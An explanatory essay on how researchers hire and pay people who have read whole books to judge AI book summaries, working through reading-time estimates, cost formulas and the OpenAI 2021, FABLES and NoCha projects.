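# Finding and paying people who have read the whole book: how researchers get reliable judgements on book-length tasks

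## Why someone has to read the whole book, and what that costs

Researchers who build or test language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, often want to know whether a model can take in a whole book and give a correct account of it. They usually ask the model for a summary or ask it about the plot. To score the result, they need a ground truth, the answer or judgement they treat as correct. Almost anyone can supply one for a news article in a few minutes. For a novel, it has to come from a reader, which here means someone who has read the entire book and gives judgements about it (research papers also use "annotator" or "labeler"). Readers need a long time and are expensive to hire. Three projects that hired them between 2021 and 2024 covered 40, 26 and 67 books.

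### What only a reader can judge

A reader has to know the book to judge whether a summary of it is accurate or leaves out something important. Anyone can tell from the summary alone whether its sentences hang together, and according to Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *FABLES*, earlier research on book-length summaries had kept to qualities of that kind because hiring people to read the books cost too much.

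Kim and colleagues had readers check 130 summaries that five models wrote of recent books. They first split each summary into claims, which are single statements about the book that a reader can mark as true or false. Readers marked every claim as faithful to the book in only five of the summaries. They also complained of missing information in 52% to 85% of the summaries, depending on the model. Those models date from early 2024 and newer ones have long since overtaken them, so the rates are a poor guide to the quality of summaries written today. But checking summaries has not become any easier. One summary said that a character called Patricia confronts another, June, over a manuscript, and the reader rejected the claim because Patricia never confronts June. The reader had to know the whole book to be sure of that. Readers also need to know the whole book to spot omissions, because they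 can't notice that an event is missing unless they know it happened.

In *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024), readers of eight books judged how much of the text was needed to settle each of 121 pairs of claims. Each pair had a true and a false claim about the same point in a book, differing only in the false detail. The readers decided that one or two sentences were enough for about 12% of the pairs, that a longer passage was enough for about 40%, and that the remaining 48% required reasoning over the full book. A checker who could only search the text and read a few pages of context could not have settled that last group. People wrote the pairs to test long-range understanding, so the 48% is probably higher than the share would be for statements in an ordinary summary.

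Some research on overseeing AI systems tries to train models on work that is too long or too specialised for people to check in full. One approach is to cut the work into parts small enough to check. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) did this with books at OpenAI, in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. They trained a model on the judgements of people who had not read the books, but then had to find people who had read whole books to judge the finished summaries.

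A book summary can be wrong even if raters approve every step that produced it. The model summarised passages of about 600 tokens each (a token is the unit of text a language model processes, about three quarters of an English word). It then summarised batches of those summaries, and so on up to a single summary of the book. At each step, the human raters compared the output only with the text that had gone directly into it. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand, meaning for a dance, but the model reported a proposal of marriage. A rater who sees only that passage has no grounds for objecting, and the mistake carries over into the next summary.

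Other losses occur even when no single step contains a mistake. Wu and colleagues give the examples of love or resentment that builds slowly through details each too minor for a chapter summary, and of a mystery in which an early detail matters only once the reader knows the ending. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. Most people would notice that omission without opening the book, but they could not notice a similar one in a summary of an unfamiliar novel. In the final test, summaries of full books scored significantly lower than the output of any separate step.

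Kim and colleagues tried several ways of using a model to check claims in place of human readers, including giving it the entire book, but none reliably spotted the false claims. Later models may well do better, but a project that wants to show this still has to compare their results with a ground truth from people who have read the book. With a good automatic checker, the same amount of reading could support the evaluation of many more summaries.

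### How long the reading takes

The books that Karpinska and colleagues collected, nearly all of them recent fiction, have a mean length of 98,587 words. The best source on reading speed is Brysbaert's *How many words do we read per minute?* (2019), a review of 190 studies of silent reading. It estimates that the average adult reads English non-fiction at 238 words a minute and fiction at 260. A book of the mean length would take 6.3 hours to read at the fiction speed and 6.9 hours at the non-fiction speed.

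The reading speed for fiction rests on less evidence than the size of the review suggests. Brysbaert found no study that had timed people reading a novel for pleasure, so he ran a small one in which 48 regular readers each timed themselves on the next book on their list. Their speeds varied widely, with a standard deviation of 87 words a minute, and he expects most adults to read between 200 and 320 words a minute. The average book in the collection takes 8.2 hours at the slower speed and 5.1 at the faster. Length varies even more than speed. At 260 words a minute, the shortest book takes under two and a half hours and the longest about sixteen and a half.

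Karpinska and colleagues give a higher figure, at least 8 to 10 hours for an average book, but do not explain how they arrived at it. For a book of 98,587 words, it implies a reading speed of 164 to 205 words a minute, well below Brysbaert's averages. Their estimate is probably still the better one for budgeting.

One reason is that Brysbaert left out studies in which people read to retrieve facts afterwards, and a reader who expects to judge dozens of detailed claims is doing something close to that. He cites an older estimate, by the reading researcher Carver, that people preparing for a multiple-choice test read 200 words a minute. At that speed, the reading would take 8.2 hours. But Brysbaert is sceptical of the theory behind the estimate, which holds that people switch between fixed speeds according to their purpose.

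People also read more slowly when nobody is watching. In one experiment that Brysbaert describes, students took 34 minutes to read a textbook chapter in a laboratory and 69 minutes at home, and understood it equally well. He also converts data from a Russian e-book app to about 187 English words a minute, a speed at which the average book would take 8.8 hours. The typical e-reader user read *Mockingjay*, a 101,000-word novel, faster than that, finishing in seven hours, but it is a page-turner that its readers had chosen themselves. A contractor works at home on an assigned book, and OpenAI's contractors took more than 12 hours on average.

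Nine hours seems a fair planning figure for a novel of ordinary length. It is the middle of the range Karpinska and colleagues give, and is more than a full working day.

### What one judgement costs

A project can pay people to read the book for the study (paid reading), or it can hire people who have already read it for their own reasons (prior readers) and pay them only for the judging.

The same formula covers both. Let w be the hourly wage, R the hours of reading that the project pays for, J the hours that one judgement takes, and n the number of judgements that one reader gives about one book. Let B be the price of the copy and F the cost of finding the reader, which includes advertising, screening and instruction. One judgement then costs

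(w(R + nJ) + B + F) / n

or, rearranged,

wJ + (wR + B + F) / n.

The rearranged form separates wJ, the cost that recurs with every judgement, from the one-off cost per reader and book. Only the one-off part shrinks as n grows.

A hypothetical project pays a reader $25 an hour for nine hours of reading, and spends $15 on the copy and $20 on finding the reader. Each judgement takes seven and a half minutes, a rate of eight an hour. The wage and pace are realistic because Karpinska and colleagues paid roughly $18 to $30 an hour, and their readers wrote six to ten claim pairs an hour.

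If the reader gives a single judgement, the project pays $263.13 (25 × 9.125 + 15 + 20), of which $225 is for the reading. If the reader gives 30 judgements, the total rises to $353.75, or $11.79 each. The other 29 judgements together add only about $91, so a project that has paid for nine hours of reading has good reason to ask for more than one.

Wu and colleagues saved reading time in the same way on a much smaller scale. During training, a rater spent about two and a half minutes reading a passage and a minute and a half comparing two summaries of it. Asking for three comparisons per passage cut the reading time per comparison to about 0.8 minutes. But they note that judgements based on one reading are more strongly correlated with each other.

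With books, the drawback limits how large n should be. Thirty judgements from one person about one novel share that person's misreadings and that novel's peculiarities, so they carry less information than thirty judgements spread over thirty novels. Readers who also have to write the test items may run short of good ones. Karpinska and colleagues found that meaningful, difficult pairs became much harder to write after the first 10 to 15 per book. The savings also shrink as n grows. In the invented project, 100 judgements would cost $5.73 each, and the price would never fall below $3.13 however many were collected.

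A large n makes judgements cheap and leaves books expensive. With $10,000, and 30 judgements per book, the invented project can afford 28 books.

Hiring people who have already read the book changes this more than any increase in n could. With R at zero and everything else the same, 30 judgements cost $128.75, or $4.29 each, and the $10,000 covers 77 books. But F goes up, because the project has to find someone who has read a particular book, and that reader's memory of it may be months old. Prior readers save $225 a book in this example, so hiring them is cheaper as long as finding one costs less than $225 more than finding someone willing to read any book.

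Judging can take about as long as reading the book. Kim and colleagues hired people who had already read the books and paid them $200 per book for about 11 hours of judging. At the same rate, nine hours of reading would have added about $164 per book.

### Famous books and new books

Prior readers are easiest to find for famous books, which have millions of readers, and a project could recruit several for one title within days. But famous books are prone to contamination, which means that the book, or writing about it, is in a model's training data, so the model can answer without using the text it is given. Famous books come with study guides, reviews and encyclopedia articles, and researchers have repeatedly found that models can draw on this material. A good summary of such a book may draw heavily on other people's summaries. The reader's verdict on each claim is still valid, but the score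 no longer measures what the researchers set out to measure.

Some projects try to rule out contamination with a closed-book test, asking the model the same questions without the text and taking a poor score as a sign that the book is safe to use. Karpinska and colleagues reject this inference because a model may remember too little of a book to answer without the text but still benefit from what it remembers when given the text. They conclude that the safest material is newly written, such as novels published after the model's training data was collected.

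New novels are not in models' training data, but few people have read them either, and it may be impossible to find a suitable person who has already read a given title. The project can then pay someone to read it. Kim and colleagues call this infeasible for books of 100,000 tokens or more when annotation is the only purpose. OpenAI had done it three years earlier, so the claim is too strong in general, but it fairly describes what a university budget allows.

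New books also become less reliable as tests over time. A novel from 2023 was a clean test for the models of early 2024 but may be in the training data of their successors. Researchers who want to keep testing new models therefore have to keep adding books and finding readers for them, and they pay the one-off costs in the formula again with every batch.

Popular novels are a partial solution in their first year or so, because enough people have read them for researchers to find readers, and a model whose training data ends before publication cannot have seen them. Kim and colleagues and Karpinska and colleagues both used books from 2023 and 2024 that their readers said they had already read. Wu and colleagues also chose popular new books, the 40 published in 2020 that ranked highest on the book-rating site Goodreads, but they paid people to read them.

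## Paying contractors to read 40 new books: OpenAI, 2021

Wu and colleagues already employed a pool of contractors to judge short pieces of text, so they didn't have to start by finding readers, as most projects do. To get judgements on summaries of whole books, they assigned books to contractors from this pool and paid them for the reading. The test covered 40 books and took more than a thousand hours of reading and writing.

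### Training on pieces of books

The model was a version of GPT-3, the language model OpenAI introduced in 2020, and could process only 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 words, at a time. It summarized a whole book in the stages described earlier, starting with about 200 passages. At each stage, contractors wrote some summaries for the model to imitate and, for other texts, chose the better of two summaries the model had written. For much of the project, the contractors worked only on the openings of books. A model trained only on openings later did about as well on whole books as one trained on every part.

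None of this required anyone to read a book, so the team couldn't use it to tell whether a finished summary was right. Their main measure of success was the overall quality of summaries of books the model had never seen, and they needed people who had read those books to judge it.

### The contractors

The hiring process and many of the contractors came from an earlier OpenAI project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), in which Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained a model to summarise Reddit posts. They hired through the freelancing platform Upwork and two labelling companies, Scale and Lionbridge. New contractors first did paid training on a shared set of summaries, and for some of these they learned immediately which summary the researchers had preferred and why. The researchers kept people who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough, and dismissed the weakest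 performers as the project went on. In a voluntary survey of 21 contractors, 45% were American and 30% Filipino, and about 85% had at least an undergraduate degree.

Wu and colleagues paid their contractors by the hour and gave them fairly extensive training material. All the contractors were fluent in English, and most were native speakers. They often received detailed comments on their work from another contractor and could reply. The researchers also talked with them frequently on Slack, a workplace chat service. The researchers thank 42 contractors by name, so if all of them had taken part in the book test, each would have read about two books.

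An hourly wage suits this kind of work because contractors paid a fixed fee per book earn more per hour by skimming. However, with an hourly wage the project pays more when contractors read slowly.

Quality control was harder for books than for short texts such as Reddit posts, which a researcher could read in a minute. To check a rating of a novel, a researcher would have had to read the whole novel. The main remaining check was to give each book to two people and see whether they agreed.

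### How the test worked

The team took 40 books from the Goodreads list for 2020. Of these, 34 were fiction, including fantasy, thrillers, romance and historical novels, and six were non-fiction. All were too new to be in GPT-3's training data, although a few belonged to older series that the data covered. Popularity gave the researchers a simple rule for choosing books, but they didn't need it to find readers because the project paid people to read the books.

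OpenAI assigned two contractors to each book and reimbursed them for the copy. Each contractor read the book, wrote a summary of it, and then rated the models' summaries and the other contractor's. Because the contractors wrote their summaries before rating any, the models' summaries could not influence theirs.

Contractors rated each summary from 1 to 7 on overall quality, accuracy, coverage of the important events, coherence, and abstraction. Abstraction meant how far a summary described larger arcs and themes instead of listing events. Contractors were instructed to judge each summary relative to its length, so that a short one would not lose marks merely for covering less than a long one.

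Each contractor had many summaries to rate. The team tested two models, with 6 billion and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and made three versions of each. One version learned only by imitating the contractors' summaries. The other two also learned from the contractors' choices between pairs of summaries, one on the openings of books and the other on all parts. The team ran the imitation version at three settings and generated three summaries from every version and setting, which makes 2 × (3 + 2) × 3 = 30 model summaries per book. This fits the count for Barack Obama's *A Promised Land*, for which the larger model produced nine summaries with the imitation version and six with the other two.

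One of the lowest-rated examples that Wu and colleagues print shows why the contractors needed to read the books. In Suzanne Redfearn's novel *In an Instant*, a girl called Finn dies in a crash and watches over her family as a ghost. In the model's summary, the crash kills Finn's best friend, Mo, who survives in the book and investigates what happened. Mo turns up at a wedding later in the summary, so someone who hadn't read the book could notice the contradiction but not tell which statement was false. The summary also makes Finn's brother Oz the brother of another character, Vance, and nothing else in it reveals that mistake. The summary received 1.5 for accuracy and 2 overall.

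OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) reports that more than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, about the average for human-written summaries, and more than 15% scored 5. On average, the model's summaries were still significantly worse than the contractors'.

When two contractors had read the same book, they agreed on which of two model summaries was better nearly 80% of the time, compared with about 72% in the Reddit project and 50% for guessing. Agreement depends heavily on how different the summaries are. In the Reddit project, contractors agreed with researchers about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and 85% on the easiest. The book test compared summaries from weak and strong models, so many of its comparisons were probably easy, and its higher agreement does not show that people judge summaries of novels more reliably than summaries of short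 posts.

The comparison with human work also required a second reader, because contractors can't be expected to rate their own summaries impartially and the judge must have read the same book. In the printed examples, the human summaries have scores such as 6.3 and 5.7, which a single whole-number rating cannot produce. Either a third person rated them or someone rated them more than once, which suggests that they received more ratings than the description implies.

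### Hours and money

Reading a book took a contractor over 12 hours on average, and writing the summary took over an hour more. For 40 books with two readers each, the minimum is

40 × 2 × 13 = 1,040 hours,

or 26 working weeks of 40 hours. This leaves out the rating, for which Wu and colleagues report no times. If each of 31 summaries took two to three minutes, the rating would have added between 80 and 125 hours. That is a guess, but the rating would have to be many times slower before it rivalled the reading.

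Wu and colleagues say that reading a book and summarising it took over 50 times as long as one of the small tasks used in training. Thirteen hours is 780 minutes, and the ratio depends on what counts as one task:

| Small task | Minutes | Ratio to 780 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a summary, typical range | 10–15 | 52–78 |
| Writing a summary of a single passage | 6.5 | 120 |
| One comparison, done in sets of three | 3.3–5 | 156–234 |

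The claim of "over 50" therefore holds even for the slowest of these tasks, and for comparisons it is a considerable understatement.

Wu and colleagues use the same ratio to compare their training method with paying people to read whole books. Their largest training runs used about 100,000 written summaries and comparisons, and they calculate that the same hours of work would have produced human summaries of at most 2,000 books, one for each book. At 13 hours each, 2,000 summaries take 26,000 hours, or 15.6 minutes for each of the 100,000 small tasks, which is slightly more than even the slow ones took. If all 100,000 had been comparisons, at 3.3 to 5 minutes each, the hours would have covered only about 430 to 640 books. The true figure depends on the mix of summaries and comparisons, so 2,000 is an upper limit.

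Even 2,000 would have been a large collection at the time. Wu and colleagues note that sets of book summaries from online study guides typically covered a few hundred well-known titles, and they cite one with 439. But they doubt that training on whole books would have worked with the methods they had, because a model would have to learn which of many thousands of words mattered to each sentence of a summary. Their model also couldn't take in a whole book, since its limit was 2,048 tokens.

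Testing took much less labour than training. The 1,040 hours of testing were 4% of the 26,000 hours of training labour, or just under a fifth if the training tasks were all comparisons done at the fastest pace.

Wu and colleagues do not state the wage, so any dollar figure depends on an assumed rate. Techzine's *'OpenAI pays human contractors as little as $15 an hour'* repeats a later NBC News report about the company's data-labelling contractors in general. Another summarisation project, *SQuALITY* (2022), paid its student writers $20 an hour. The reading and writing would have cost $15,600 at $15 an hour, or $20,800 at $20. Eighty copies of the books at an assumed $15 each would add $1,200.

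The design is also expensive per book. Two readers spend 13 hours each, so at the $25 an hour assumed in the earlier worked example, a book costs $680, including two copies but not the rating. A $10,000 budget would cover 14 books, half as many as in that example, where one person read each book in nine hours and wrote no summary.

### Why the reading took more than 12 hours

At 260 words a minute, Brysbaert's average for reading fiction, a person can read about 187,000 words in 12 hours, the length of a long novel. If the 40 books had averaged 100,000 words, the contractors would have read at most 139 words a minute, slower than most audiobook narrators, who speak at 140 to 180.

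The length of the books probably explains some of the gap. Wu and colleagues list titles, authors and genres but not word counts. Several of the books are very long, including *A Promised Land*, Sarah J. Maas's *House of Earth and Blood* and Christopher Paolini's *To Sleep in a Sea of Stars*, each over 700 pages. If the books averaged 150,000 words, the contractors would have read about 208 words a minute, which is slow for fiction but within the range that Brysbaert expects of most adults.

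Longer texts do not seem to slow people down in themselves. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports that in Brysbaert's review, reading speeds varied widely in studies with very short passages and were closer to the average in studies with longer ones.

The task is a more likely cause, because the contractors knew they would have to write a summary and then judge about 30 others, which gave them good reason to take notes and reread confusing chapters. Time spent on notes may well have counted as reading time. *The Myth of Normal Reading* argues that people read differently depending on their goals, and points out that average speeds differ considerably even between standard reading tests. The figure of 139 words a minute is almost the same as the 138 that Carver gave for people memorising a text to recall it freely, but the match depends on an assumed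 book length and is probably a coincidence.

Two smaller factors may also have slowed the reading. A minority of the contractors were not native speakers, and people read more slowly in a second language. The contractors were paid by the hour, which gave them no reason to hurry.

Separating these causes would require word counts, but long books and careful reading could account for most of the difference. Nine hours is still a reasonable allowance for a novel of ordinary length when the reader only has to judge claims. A project that also wants a written summary, or that picks books from a bestseller list regardless of length, should allow 13 hours or more.

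### What the team could not afford

Paying people to read whole books was expensive, which limited what else the team could find out. For example, they could not tune the sampling temperature, which controls how much randomness there is in a model's choice of words, in the usual way. Researchers normally try several temperatures on one set of books, pick the best, and then run the test on a different set. Wu and colleagues found this too expensive with whole books, so they tried three temperatures for the imitation versions on the 40 test books themselves and reported the best result for each model size.

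Choosing a setting on the test data tends to inflate the score. Here the inflated scores were those of the imitation versions, the baseline for the other training methods. The larger model still beat its baseline by a significant margin, so choosing the setting this way makes that finding more conservative. It would be a serious flaw if a team did this for the model it hoped would win.

Cheap tests on passages predicted fairly well which temperature would work best on whole books. On passages, the smaller imitation model did best at about 0.6 and the larger at about 0.3. On whole books, 0.6 was also best for the smaller model, while the larger did about equally well at all three temperatures tried. The team also used such tests to choose between versions of the model. Their last 175-billion-parameter model was worse than the one before it, and they knew this from ratings of the small tasks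 before any contractor's ratings of whole books came in.

OpenAI's researchers also studied whether an hour of a contractor's time was better spent writing summaries or comparing them. To save human time, they trained and tested models for this only on the opening passages of books. Comparing summaries was far more efficient once they had collected 10,000 to 20,000 written ones. They did not test whether this also holds for summaries of whole books.

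If a contractor who spent 12 hours reading a book could write five different summaries of it, the reading time per summary would fall to 2.4 hours. Wu and colleagues found it difficult to get contractors to write several distinct summaries of a book, but they thought the idea might still work if done well. They had a similar problem with short passages, where one person's summaries of different lengths came out much alike.

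Ratings did not have this limit, because the models could produce many different summaries of the same book, and a contractor who knew the book could rate all of them. The team got different summaries from the same model by changing where the program split the book into passages. Spread over 31 ratings, 12 hours of reading comes to about 23 minutes per rating.

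## Hiring people who had already read the book: FABLES, 2024

Wu and colleagues started from a list of popular books and paid contractors to read them. Kim and colleagues instead asked freelancers on Upwork which new books they had already read, hired 14 of them, and bought the books they named. They paid the readers $5,200 in total. The resulting dataset, FABLES, contains labels for 3,158 claims from summaries of 26 books.

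### Letting the readers choose the books

To qualify, freelancers had to report having read at least one English book published in 2023 or 2024. The 14 hired were all native English speakers, and each covered nearly two books on average. The books averaged about 121,000 tokens, or a little over 90,000 words. The shortest was Tessa Bailey's *Same Time Next Year*, at about 50,000 tokens, and the longest was Rebecca Yarros's *Fourth Wing*, at 244,000.

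This order makes recruitment much easier, because the project can take almost anyone who keeps up with new fiction. It doesn't have to pay anyone to read, and finding each reader costs little.

However, researchers who recruit this way give up control over which books are in the sample. Twelve of the 26 books are labelled romance, and most of the others are mysteries, thrillers or fantasies. Women wrote 24 of them. The sample reflects what 14 people on a freelancing site had been reading for pleasure, and it represents fiction in general poorly. People are also more likely to finish books they enjoy, so difficult novels are probably scarce in any sample collected this way.

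The list doesn't quite follow the researchers' own rules either. David Grann's *The Wager* is a work of history, and Elsie Silver's *Flawless* (2022) and Meg Mason's *Sorrow and Bliss* (2020) are old enough to have been in the models' training data.

### What a reader did

Before a reader started work, five models each summarised the book, and GPT-4 split each summary into an average of about 24 claims. Each claim had to make sense on its own, with names in place of pronouns. Kim and colleagues checked 100 claims and traced all of them back to the summaries. In a sample of 20 summaries, GPT-4 left out 3.8% of the sentences, most of them generic remarks about the story.

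The reader saw the claims on the left of the screen and the full text of the book on the right, with a keyword search. The instructions told readers to make sure they had read the whole book closely before starting, and said that they should not need to reread it to judge most claims. For each claim, the reader chose one of four labels:

- faithful, if the claim matches the book
- unfaithful, if it misrepresents the book
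- partial support, if the book bears out only part of it
- can't verify, if the book does not settle the matter

The reader could then explain the choice and paste in a quotation as evidence. After the last claim, the reader commented on the summary as a whole, covering omissions, emphasis, the order of events and factual errors. Each reader did this for all five summaries of a book, in random order.

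Kim and colleagues print one record from the dataset, for Hannah Grace's novel *Wildfire*. A summary by Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus called the book the first in its series. The reader marked the claim unfaithful, gave no quotation, and explained that *Wildfire* is the second book, after *Icebreaker*. But the same reader described the summary's claims as factual when commenting on it as a whole.

People seem to do this often when they judge a summary as a whole. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, studied four collections of shorter summaries with one human verdict per summary. They had five language models judge every sentence separately and compared the results with the human verdicts. The usual rule is that one false sentence makes a summary unfaithful. In two collections, the human verdicts followed the average of the sentence judgements more closely than this rule, whichever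 model did the judging. In the other two, this was true for three of the five models.

Zhang and colleagues also reviewed 78 sentences that all five models had flagged, taken from summaries people had judged faithful. Between 50% and 89% of these sentences contained real errors, depending on the collection. The review was small, and the summaries averaged between two and eight sentences. A FABLES summary contains about 24 claims, so a reader could more easily miss an error. Separate labels for each claim are therefore a better guide to accuracy than a single verdict on the whole summary would have been.

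Readers marked 77% of the claims faithful, 8% unfaithful, 13% partly supported and 2% impossible to verify. Among the early 2024 models, Claude 3 Opus had the highest share of faithful claims, about 90%, and the open model Mixtral had the lowest, about 70%.

Readers spent some of their time on faults that could have been caught before the summaries reached them. The researchers had left the acknowledgements and author biographies in the text, and this material affected between 19% and 35% of the summaries from four of the models. For two books, Claude 3 Opus declined to write a final summary because the parts it had to combine didn't seem to belong to one story. GPT-4 still split at least one of these refusals into claims, and a reader reported that most of those claims had nothing to do with the book.

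### Pay and hours

Kim and colleagues' fee of $200 per book and the 11 hours or so of judging give these figures:

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Total pay | 26 × $200 | $5,200 |
| Pay per summary | $200 ÷ 5 | $40 |
| Pay per hour | $200 ÷ 11 | $18.18 |
| Claims per book | 3,158 ÷ 26 | 121 |
| Time per claim | 660 minutes ÷ 121 | about 5.5 minutes |
| Pay per claim | $5,200 ÷ 3,158 | $1.65 |

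The time per claim includes the comments on whole summaries, so it slightly overstates the time spent on a label and its evidence.

The paper's appendix gives somewhat different figures of $200 to $250 per book and around 10 hours, or $20 to $25 an hour. Few of the original readers can have received more than $200, since the total matches 26 payments of that amount. The appendix also lists an annotation time of 1.5 to 2.5 hours, which must be for a single summary, because five would then take 7.5 to 12.5 hours, in line with the other estimates.

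The hours varied widely, with a standard deviation of 6.34. A reader one standard deviation faster than average finished in under five hours and earned about $43 an hour, while a reader one standard deviation slower took more than 17 hours and earned less than $12 an hour. The flat fee made the budget predictable, but readers bore the risk that a book would take a long time. Requiring quotations limited how much they could gain by skimming.

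Readers' pay made up roughly 95% of the total cost, excluding the copies of the books. Generating all 130 summaries by machine cost about $288, and splitting them into claims cost about $8. Automatic checking was unreliable and, at the time, not much cheaper than human checking. In a trial on seven of the books, using Claude 3 Opus to check claims against the full text cost about $1.48 per claim.

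None of the 11 hours was spent reading. According to the paper, the readers had already read the books for enjoyment before they took the job. The Decoder reported instead, in *Anthropic's Claude 3 beats OpenAI's GPT-4 at text summarization*, that the researchers asked the readers to read the books in advance in their own time, which would have been unpaid work.

If Kim and colleagues had paid for the reading at the same hourly rate, 8 to 10 hours would have added $145 to $182 per book. Over 26 books, that would have added $3,800 to $4,700, raising the total from $5,200 to between $9,000 and $9,900. The original $5,200 would have covered only 13 to 15 books. If the reading had taken 12 hours, as it did for OpenAI's contractors, it would have cost about $218 per book, more than the judging.

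### Why finding evidence took so long

Readers spent five and a half minutes per claim, a long time for a book they had already read, and probably used most of it to find quotations. They supplied quotations for all but 107 claims, and the evidence for a claim averaged 195 tokens, or nearly 150 words. For a typical book, the quotations total about 17,000 words, nearly a fifth of the book's length, although readers could use the same passage for several summaries. Their own explanations and comments came to only about 2,200 words per book.

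A keyword search will often find the scene that settles a claim about the plot, but it helps much less with claims about themes. One reader knew at once whether a book dealt with the scars of colonialism, but found it hard to choose a supporting passage because the book's themes were mostly implicit. Another could have given 20 or 30 quotations for a single broad claim. A third wrote that for claims about style and intent, "an accurate citation would be the whole book". Partly true claims were also slow to assess because they needed more detailed support.

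Readers cannot refute some false claims with a quotation, because no passage in a novel states that a certain event never happens. One summary described a retired spy called Maggie as a skilled assassin, and the reader could only answer that nothing in the book really supported this. Kim and colleagues analysed the unfaithful claims and found that readers had rejected about a fifth of them for lack of support.

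The evidence the readers provided was of limited use to anyone else. For the claims they marked unfaithful, their quotations supported every part of their reasoning only a little over half the time. Many of the quotations were also hard to follow for someone who hadn't read the book, because they used pronouns where the claims used names. Even with the readers' explanations, the researchers set aside 42 of the 247 unfaithful labels as unclear.

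A project with less money could ask for quotations only when a reader finds something wrong. In FABLES, readers marked about 26 claims per book as unfaithful or partly supported. If those took five and a half minutes each and the other 95 took one minute each, a book would need about four hours instead of 11. The one minute is a guess, and problem claims may take longer than average. The judgements would also be less reliable, because readers who look for a quotation go back to the text and can discover that they have misremembered it.

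### Taking readers at their word

Kim and colleagues took the readers' word that they had read the books, though people have a motive to exaggerate when the answer leads to paid work. Paid annotators can also be careless. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), researchers spent almost £800 on online crowdworkers to judge summaries. Despite screening, several pilots and a bonus for passing, only 24% of the workers passed an attention check designed to be easy. The researchers concluded that crowdworkers are unsuited to tasks that combine long inputs with potentially subjective judgements. The small group of freelancers Kim and colleagues recruited may well have been more careful, but this result is a reason not to assume so.

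A common safeguard is to hide questions with known answers among the real ones. In *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025), these made up 5% to 10% of the questions put to crowdworkers, and the researchers rejected the work of anyone who failed them. This is harder with a new novel that researchers haven't read. They could plant a claim from a different novel, but that would catch only the most careless readers. Kim and colleagues mention no test of this kind.

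The task offered some indirect evidence that the annotators had read their books. Someone who had never opened the book could have found support for many claims about the plot by searching the text on the screen, but comments on omissions would have been much harder to fake. A reader of Rebecca Ross's *Divine Rivals* complained that a summary left out that two characters, Carver and Roman, are the same person. A reader of Emma Cline's *The Guest* listed several missing episodes and explained what each added to the story. Someone who hadn't read the book would have needed a detailed plot summary from elsewhere to write such comments. Outright deception therefore seems unlikely. It is more likely that some annotators had read their books quickly, or some time before the task.

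### Finding a second reader

The best way to check one reader's judgements is to have another reader of the same book judge the same claims, but Kim and colleagues managed this for only two of the 26 books. The second set of labels covered 115 claims, about half the number that two average books yielded, and matched the first set on 105 (91.3%).

That figure flatters the readers somewhat, because most claims are faithful and two people who marked nearly everything faithful would usually agree. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this. It is the agreement beyond what chance would produce, as a share of the most that was possible:

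κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kim and colleagues report a kappa of 0.621, which implies that the readers would have agreed on about 77% of the claims by chance. Their actual agreement was about 62% of the way from that level to perfect agreement. This is conventionally considered substantial agreement, but the figure is based on ten disagreements about two books.

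Second readers are scarce because the project hired people who had already read the books. The first reader can bring any recent book, but the second must have read that particular one. Suppose that one in fifty keen readers of new fiction has read a given title. A project would have to ask about fifty people to expect one match. In a pool of 14, the chance that at least one of the other 13 people has read it is only 23%. OpenAI avoided the problem by assigning each of its 40 books to two readers.

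Karpinska and colleagues recruited readers the same way and ran into the same difficulty. They had second readers check claims about six of their 67 books. All but one of these people already belonged to their team of readers, and the other was a volunteer who read the book just for this task.

Cost was also an obstacle. At $200 to $250 a book, second readers for all of FABLES would have cost another $5,200 to $6,500, not counting the cost of finding them. As a result, the labels for 24 of the books depend on one person's reading. This matters least for plain facts about the plot and most for themes, motives and partly true claims, where careful readers can differ. The researchers checked whether each reader's judgements were consistent with one another, but this check could miss a reader who had misunderstood the book.

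Because of the expense, some later projects have not used readers of whole books. For *LongNovel* (2026), a dataset for testing whether models can detect errors in summaries, 16 annotators worked on 29 Chinese novels in pieces of 2,000 to 6,000 tokens. One person summarised each piece and two others revised the summary, so none of them needed to know the whole novel. Language models then inserted errors into some of these summaries. The researchers know where the inserted errors are, but these may not resemble the errors that models make unprompted. To include natural errors, the researchers also collected ordinary model-written summaries and used other models to make the initial judgement of which ones were wrong.

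## Having readers write the test questions: NoCha, 2024 onward

The labels in FABLES apply only to the summaries that five models wrote in early 2024. To add a sixth model, Kim and colleagues would have had to send readers 26 new summaries, at $40 each, and hope that they still remembered the books. Karpinska and colleagues, four of whom had also worked on FABLES, instead had readers write pairs of claims, one true and one false, about books they had read. Each model then had to identify the true claims. The resulting benchmark, NoCha (short for "A Novel Challenge"), has 1,001 pairs about 67 books.

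The answers exist before a model takes the test, so a program can score any number of later models without more work from readers. Collecting and checking the pairs cost about $3,330, or about $300 for each of the 11 models in the original paper. The cost per model falls with every model the team adds.

NoCha tests only whether a model can check a statement about a book, so a model could do well on it and still write summaries that leave out half the plot. A program also can't tell whether a model had good reasons for a correct answer, so checking its explanations still took someone who knew the book. Three of the researchers did this for seven books they had read, and found mistakes in 15 of the 69 explanations that OpenAI's GPT-4o gave for correct answers. For the other four models, the share ranged from 17% to 66%.

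### What a pair lets a non-reader check

The NoCha website gives an example pair of claims about *The Tainted Cup*, a 2024 mystery set in an invented world. Both concern a character, Nusis, and a "reagents key" found in another character's wooden chest. In the true claim, Nusis can't work out what type of portal the key opens, despite her professional skills, while in the false claim she uses those skills to work it out. The reader who wrote the pair explained that the "key" is actually the cure for a kind of poisoning, which is why Nusis fails.

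Someone who hasn't read the book can check much of this. The two claims describe the same event and contradict each other, so they can't both be true. Neither is a matter of taste, and the explanation, if it is right, settles both. A checker given only the false claim would have to ask what really happened in the book, but the true claim supplies the answer. For the same reason, pairs in which the "false" claim might also be true tend to be easy to spot.

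The researchers asked readers to keep each claim to about one sentence. In each pair, the true claim had to be indisputably true, and the false claim had to be indisputably false as a whole but contain some truth. They told readers not to make false claims by swapping in a random name, because that would be too easy to detect. If a book belonged to a series, a model had to be able to judge the claims from that book alone.

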